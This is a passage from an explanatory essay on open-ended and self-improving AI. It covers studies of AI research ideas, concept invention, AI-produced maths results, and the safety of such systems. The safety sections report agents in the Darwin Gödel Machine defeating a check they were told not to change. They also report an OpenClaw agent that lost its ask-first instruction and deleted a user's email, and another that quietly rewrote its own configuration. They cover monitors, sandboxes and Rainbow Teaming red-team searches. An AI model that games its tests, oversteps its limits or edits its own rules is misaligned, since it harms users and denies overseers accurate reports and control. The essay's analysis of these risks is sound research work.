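Research ideas are a more demanding test than metaphors because they can fail. An earlier study by Chenglei Si and others found that experts judged a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system that produced those ideas wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

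In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had people carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a person or the system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours doing the experiments and writing a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores are out of 10.

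| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. Even their novelty scores fell, so an idea that looks new in a proposal may look less new once somebody has worked it out in detail. The study used a 2024 model and covered only research on language processing, so it doesn't show how well current models would do. The results still show that a judge of written proposals, human or machine, can be badly wrong, so a system that keeps ideas because they sound interesting will probably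 keep many that turn out worse when carried out.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared collections of ideas instead of scoring them one at a time. They took 11,683 published papers, found four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one, and asked nine models for a new idea based on the same works. Only 12 percent of the human papers were mainly motivated by a missing connection between existing lines of work, compared with 47 to 64 percent of the models' ideas. The models also proposed merging existing methods far more often, while people more often explained something, measured it or found where it fails.

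This comparison favours people somewhat. Their ideas had survived months of work and peer review, while each model was given a few titles and abstracts and answered once. The prompt also included an instruction to look for gaps across the papers, which may have encouraged the models to connect ideas. Even so, the difference is large and appeared in every model. An open-ended algorithm that uses such a model to generate the next idea would probably get many combinations.

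The workshop manuscript by Sakana's AI Scientist is good evidence that a system can turn an idea into a readable paper. But reviewers at such a workshop judge whether the work is sound and interesting enough to discuss, so a paper can pass with an idea that any graduate student might have had.

### New concepts and ways to judge them

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that current systems search well but can't change the space they search. The paper describes two gaps. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing a new concept, such as number or entropy, and continuing to use it. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new concept whose benefits appear only later, perhaps on problems that nobody could state without it.

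They give a test for whether a concept is worth adding. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find with a given amount of searching, L′(f) the length once the concept is available, and c the length of the concept's own definition. The concept has to meet two conditions:

- It saves space overall: c + ΣL′(f) < ΣL(f), where Σ means adding up over all the tasks.
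- It makes at least one task solvable that the system couldn't solve before with the same amount of searching.

For example, suppose a programming language has no command for sorting a list. Ten programs that need sorting take 60 lines each, or 600 in total. Defining a sorting command takes 40 lines and shortens each program to 25, so the new total is 40 + 250 = 290. An eleventh program, which sorts in many places, was too long for the system to find without the command but is now short enough.

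The two conditions don't quite work together as written. Cao and Yang give an unsolved task an infinite length, so any task that meets the second condition makes the old total infinite. The first condition then holds however long the definition is, unless some task remains unsolved, in which case the new total is also infinite and the condition fails. Adding up the lengths of only the tasks that the system could already solve would fix this.

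They sort existing systems into four levels:

| Level | What the system can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Answer directly, without testing and improving the answer | Ordinary chatbots |
| L1 | Improve its answers using a fixed test | AlphaEvolve |
| L2 | Build some reusable concepts, or search among research ideas, within limits that people set | DreamCoder, the AI Scientist |
| L3 | Invent concepts and the tests for judging them | None |

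DreamCoder solves programming tasks, turns recurring pieces of code from its solutions into new commands, and uses those commands on later tasks. This does expand its vocabulary, though people choose the tasks and the test. Cao and Yang also treat the Red Queen Gödel Machine as a partial exception with respect to the verifier, because its evaluators evolve.

The vocabulary gap seems less fundamental than Cao and Yang suggest. People can define many new concepts in terms of old ones, as DreamCoder does with its commands, so a system that only recombines things can still produce new vocabulary. It can generate millions of definitions, and the hard part is choosing which to keep. Cao and Yang themselves call this choice the deeper obstacle, and stepping stones pose the same problem.

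### Two mathematical results from late 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way. Rotating ordinary space around an axis, for example, keeps every point of the axis on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem asks whether every well-behaved operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) has an invariant subspace besides the zero point and the whole space. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that has none, so the answer is no.

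*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three independent checkers, which all accepted it. It also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

The construction counts as unlikely in at least a weak sense, since many capable people had failed to find one. It isn't independent, because the model learned from human mathematics. People had also posed the question and built counterexamples in Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles, so looking for one in a Hilbert space was a natural strategy. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, so it isn't incomprehensible either. Judging how new the central idea is takes mathematicians who know the earlier constructions well, because proof checkers can't measure novelty.

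The other result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which AI produced in November. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) asks whether anyone will ever understand the proof. If nobody does, it will be a much better example of an incomprehensible idea than the generated images, because its truth doesn't depend on the quirks of a neural network. But the proof is only a few weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether people can't understand it or just haven't had time to study it.

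Neither result is much evidence about open-ended algorithms. Anthropic credits a Claude research model with the counterexample, but that doesn't explain how the model searched. It may have kept an archive of partial results or followed one line of argument to the end. People also posed both problems, and each has a definite test of success, so the results belong with AlphaEvolve at L1 on Cao and Yang's scale. They show that an AI can reach ideas people had missed even when it doesn't choose its own problems.

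### Making strange ideas useful

All of these successes had a way to check results without relying on taste. A game has a winner, the learner's accuracy measures the generated images, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. Such a check lets a system keep an idea even if it looks absurd to every human expert.

Most research proposals and works of art can't be checked quickly, so the system needs a judge, and a judge with human taste will tend to reject strange ideas. Removing the judge doesn't help much, because most strange ideas are worthless. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins might end up producing obscure theorems and useless molecules.

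Cao and Yang suggest postponing the judgement by keeping, for a while, concepts that look useless, trying them on later problems, and deleting those that never help. This is much like an archive of stepping stones with a rule for deleting entries. It still needs a rule for how long to keep a concept, and the history of science suggests that a concept could take a very long time to prove useful.

Another approach is to use a quick estimate of an idea's value and correct it whenever a real result comes in. The estimate might be how much a new concept shortens the description of existing data. Cao and Yang warn that a system may learn to score well on the estimate instead of finding good ideas. Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, had this problem when some of its rules assigned themselves undeserved credit. Real results also take time. The projects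 in Si and colleagues' study needed about 100 hours each, and a drug trial can take years.

Hughes and colleagues suggest building systems that teach people what they find and point out unexpected results that may be important. The chess study is a small example of how this could work. However, a system rewarded for teaching would favour ideas that people can learn, and so lose some of the alien thinking that Clune hopes for. That loss seems acceptable for work that people need to oversee. In mathematics, where a checker can verify a proof that nobody understands, it makes more sense to keep the strange results and let people try to understand them later.

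## Can open-ended systems be kept safe?

An engineer can start to predict what an ordinary reinforcement learning agent will do by reading its reward rule. The rule may be flawed. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. But the engineer can still compare the agent's behaviour with a written goal. With an open-ended algorithm, the engineer writes rules for producing and keeping new things, and those rules might not describe the result the engineer hopes for.

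*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) compares the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy. The designer's goal can differ from what the algorithm rewards, and both can differ from what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, with intelligence as a by-product. Humans want sweet food and sex because these desires helped our ancestors reproduce in their environment, but many people now use birth control to have sex without reproducing.

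Ecoffet and colleagues see some hope in this. Justice and deep intellectual work exist partly because people stopped living only to reproduce, so a designer might want agents to outgrow what the search rewarded. But people judge that outcome by their own values, and an AI that outgrew its incentives might be just as pleased with values we would hate. Capable agents might reason their way to moral truths if these exist independently of anyone's opinion, but philosophers dispute whether they do.

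The results are also unpredictable by design. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that if a system keeps producing novelty, some later artifact will always be harder to foresee than the present ones. A safety test therefore covers only the kinds of artifact that exist when somebody runs it. Artifacts that are hard to foresee are not necessarily dangerous, and POET's stranger landscapes, for example, harmed nobody.

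They express this with R_t(A), the harm that an overseer at time t expects from artifact A, and ε, the maximum acceptable harm. A safety certificate fails if R_t is at most ε for one artifact but above ε for a later one. Under this definition, the overseer can already tell at time t that the later artifact is too risky. It is worse if the overseer wrongly expects little harm, which becomes more likely as artifacts become less like anything the overseer has seen.

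The longer an open-ended system runs, the greater the risk. Suppose each new artifact has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous and getting past every check. The chance that at least one gets through is then about 1 percent in a run of 100 artifacts and about 86 percent in a run of 20,000.

### Clune's concerns in 2019

Clune wrote in 2019 that AI-generating algorithms were a more dangerous route to general AI than building it by hand. One reason was that a team might add the last missing ingredient to a system that had done little of interest, give it enough computing power, and suddenly set off a runaway process. He imagined a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes up to find sentient life. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected visible progress first, but the first team to succeed might not realise it until afterwards.

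No such jump has happened in the experiments so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks to match a good human-designed agent. This is weak reassurance, because the jump Clune describes would come only once every ingredient was in place.

He also worried that competing to survive in a simulated world could give agents bad values, since violence and deception may help them win and the designer may not notice that the rules reward such behaviour. If fierce competition turned out to be the fastest route to superhuman AI, some organisations might use it anyway.

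Most current systems start from language models trained on human text, so their values don't come from a simulated fight for survival. But self-improvement can weaken their safety training. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes agents that trained on data they had generated and then carried out harmful instructions they had previously refused. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that safety training is often shallow, that agents trust unchecked information, and that repeated rounds of improvement strengthen their focus on finishing the task. These hypotheses would explain why good initial values may not last.

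Clune's other concern was that nobody would understand the resulting AI. Engineers who build an AI piece by piece know roughly what each piece is for, but an AI-generating algorithm might produce one enormous black box. He conceded that ordinary neural networks were already so hard to understand that the difference might not matter. Researchers might eventually work out how the system worked, but they would need to understand it around the time it became powerful.

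The process might harm the agents too. Animals suffered enormously as evolution produced human intelligence. If simulated agents can feel pain, an algorithm that copies evolution might repeat that suffering. Clune asked whether researchers should avoid such algorithms even if they work.

### Control against creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and limits what they can tell each other. The free society will probably invent more, including weapons it would have been better off without, while the controlled society may never reach the technology it wants.

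Experiments with open-ended algorithms suggest what particular restrictions might cost.

| Restriction | Reason for it | Evidence of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Results can't move between lines of work | A dangerous result can't spread | Without transfers, POET solved no extremely challenging course |
| Agents can't risk damage | Robots don't break | Walkers trained directly, with a heavy penalty for falls, stopped at gaps and never learned to jump |
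| A new version can't score below its parent | Faults don't build up | The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had two ancestors that scored below their parents |
| Each change must be small | Reviewers can keep up | In the rebuilt Picbreeder, language models took smaller steps than people and made less varied pictures |
| Agents can't edit the rules for testing and selecting them | Agents can't reward themselves | Hyperagents could not improve this part of their own search |

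None of these experiments measured safety, and the Picbreeder comparison differs in more than step size. How much a restriction limits progress also varies between systems. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites a research agent's code and builds only on the best version so far. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that people had developed over two years. A system can evidently make progress without keeping worse versions, but nobody ran the same search with an archive for comparison.

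Sheth and colleagues say that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving two necessarily worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw, a popular AI agent whose users share add-on skills. Within 60 days of launch, the collection had more than 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Security didn't keep up with growth in this case, but that doesn't show the tradeoff is unavoidable, because a better automatic check could make a system safer without slowing it down or making its results less novel.

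People can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process such as evolution has made. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations by choosing every parent. But when Australians released cane toads to control a pest, nobody controlled the toads once they were loose, and they did great ecological damage without solving the problem. These cases are a reason to keep control over which artifacts reproduce, and to be very careful about releasing them.

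### When people can't follow the results

Hughes and colleagues list risks at each point where people and an open-ended AI exchange knowledge. The AI may discover things that can be used for harm, or act on a discovery before anyone has examined it. People may be unable to steer a system that has no clear objective for them to change. Society may adapt too slowly, or get caught in feedback loops like those behind stock-market flash crashes. Two systems, each safe and inventive on its own, might interact so badly that both stop producing anything new, just when people need new solutions.

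Hughes and colleagues' main concern is that people will stop understanding the artifacts an open-ended system produces. Overseers who don't understand a discovery can't give informed approval or guidance. The system would also stop being open-ended for them, so Hughes and colleagues consider people's ability to keep learning from the artifacts a minimum requirement for a system worth building, as well as a safety measure.

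People could still build systems that nobody understands, and a company might run one as long as its products sold. Understanding doesn't guarantee safety either, since people could learn a great deal from a series of ever better weapons. How much understanding people need also depends on the artifact. They can set a proof aside until they understand it, but they can't do that with a program that controls a power station.

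Long-running agents can lose or rewrite their own limits, even when they are fairly simple and aren't running an open-ended search. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that had to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting the user's email, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

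### Agents that game their tests

A self-modifying agent can raise its score without getting better at its task. *Darwin Godel Machine* describes an experiment meant to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes claimed to have passed tests it had not run. Each new agent got a score from 0 to 2 for avoiding this. Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 by partly fixing the problem. Another got a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it did so by defeating the check without fixing the fault, despite an instruction not to change that part of the code. Agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code that computed it.

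More optimisation can make it more common for a score to rise without a real improvement. An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026) followed agents that repeatedly revised programs to raise a score. The share of such cases rose from 26.4 percent at 10 steps to 57.8 percent at 100.

AIDE² showed the opposite trend. Srikanth and colleagues gave the research agent one set of scores but used data the agent never saw to decide which rewrites to keep. They tested successive versions on writing code for graphics chips, a kind of task the search hadn't used. The rate of gaming fell from 55 to 32 percent, compared with 39 percent for the human-built agent.

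The two results are compatible because *SpecBench* measured gaming as an agent worked longer on one program, while Srikanth and colleagues compared different versions of an agent. Hidden grading could explain the improvement, because a rewrite that encourages gaming scores no better on the hidden data. But the experiment had no comparison run with visible grades. Even the improved agent gamed almost a third of the time.

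### Containing and reviewing a run

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents both ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach, with time limits to stop runaway programs. Zhang and colleagues also kept the final test tasks hidden from the hyperagents and published logs of every prompt, code change and result. They report no experiment on how well these measures would work on a more capable system, and warn that such systems may change faster than people can audit them. A sandbox also can't protect people from an artifact once it is taken out and used.

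A record of each agent's ancestry lets researchers find the change that introduced a fault and return to an earlier version, but it doesn't always show why the change mattered. Sheth and colleagues argue that small differences early in a run can have large effects later, which makes outcomes hard to reproduce or trace to a single cause.

People could also review each artifact before it enters the archive, so that no later artifact builds on a dangerous one. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch took about a million iterations to find one useful rule for packing items into bins. Reviewing a million programs at one minute each would take one person more than eight working years.

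Automatic monitors could screen everything and pass only suspicious cases to people. Suppose 100 of a million artifacts are dangerous, and a monitor flags 99 percent of those and 1 percent of the harmless ones. People would then have about 10,100 artifacts to review, which would take roughly 170 hours at a minute each. The monitor would still miss one dangerous artifact. An open-ended search would also produce artifacts increasingly unlike those used to measure the monitor's accuracy.

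Sheth and colleagues suggest using a language model to screen for both novelty and risk, which would add a harm check to a model of interestingness like OMNI's. They report no test of this. A search could exploit flaws in the model's judgments of risk just as it could with judgments of interestingness, and missing a harmful result is far worse than accepting a dull task. They also propose overseers that evolve alongside the system. The Red Queen Gödel Machine already evolves its evaluators, but it needs examples with known answers to check them against, and there may be none for a new kind of danger.

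Ecoffet and colleagues propose several tests that researchers could run on harmless systems first:

- Run a search for a while, make several copies, and continue each with different random numbers. If the copies soon produce very different things, watching one run says little about the next.
- Change the gravity or other physical constants in POET's simulator and see whether its walkers still cope. This is a cheap stand-in for moving a robot from simulation into the real world.
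- Ask a search to find good solutions in some niches without ever finding good ones in a list of forbidden niches.

They call the last of these selective discovery, and goal switching makes it difficult. In the Innovation Engine, pictures improved by passing through unrelated categories, so a search might have to pass through a forbidden niche to reach a wanted one. The search would also have to predict that a candidate belonged in a forbidden niche before testing it. For example, a robot that must never hit a wall can't learn which actions cause collisions by trying them.

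### Searching for a model's weaknesses

The same algorithms can help with safety. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses MAP-Elites, the grid-based archive method, to find prompts that make a target language model behave badly. The grid's rows might be kinds of harm and its columns styles of attack. A language model adapts stored prompts to fit other cells. Developers can then train the target model to resist all the stored prompts.

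*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives two reasons for using an archive to search for prompts that expose a model's weaknesses. A prompt that exposes one weakness may expose another after a small change, so goal switching helps the search. Safety training also needs varied examples, because a model that has learned to resist one attack may still fall for the next.

A single run can produce hundreds of prompts, but people choose the categories in advance, so the grid has no cell for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. The search also takes a lot of computing power and is poor at finding a prompt for one specific purpose. *Rainbow Teaming* argues that these drawbacks make the method less attractive to attackers. The method tests a model that doesn't change, while Sheth and colleagues want tests of the whole open-ended process as it runs. This is harder because a weakness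 that developers have fixed could return in a later version.

### Should the research go ahead?

Clune says he has lost sleep over this question. He thinks superintelligent AI could cure diseases and end poverty, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He also believes somebody will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. He cites methods such as Rainbow Teaming as evidence that open-ended algorithms can make AI safer.

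This last reason doesn't fully support his conclusion. Searching for weaknesses in a fixed model requires an archive and a way to vary prompts, but not a system that rewrites itself, so someone could support all the work on Rainbow Teaming and still oppose a runaway process for creating intelligence.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that letting AI improve itself with full autonomy is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", because each step would go faster as machines took over more of the work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, is less alarmed in the same article. He notes that people have used AI models to help build the next ones for years, and he thinks earlier attempts to have models train and improve new ones brought only minor gains. Much of their disagreement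 is about whether the past is a good guide to what happens once people are no longer involved.

Even within Recursive, the founders differ in tone. Clune takes the risks "extremely seriously", while Richard Socher, the chief executive, dismissed "very elaborate, very creative sci-fi scenarios", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*. Sheth and colleagues take a middle position. They don't want to restrict open-ended research broadly, but they want safety work done before large-scale deployment and sufficiently capable systems audited. They reject the hope that groups of agents will regulate themselves, because cooperation in a small experiment may not last in a long, loosely controlled run.

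Clune's argument from inevitability depends on what other developers will do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses the decision to start self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice, and argues that researchers lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes. Suppose two companies would both prefer to wait, but each would rather start now than be left behind. If each expects the other to start, both will, and their belief that the technology was inevitable will have helped bring it about. An agreement that each could verify might let both wait. Without one, a careful developer who stays out may leave the work to a less careful one, which is the outcome Clune wants to prevent.
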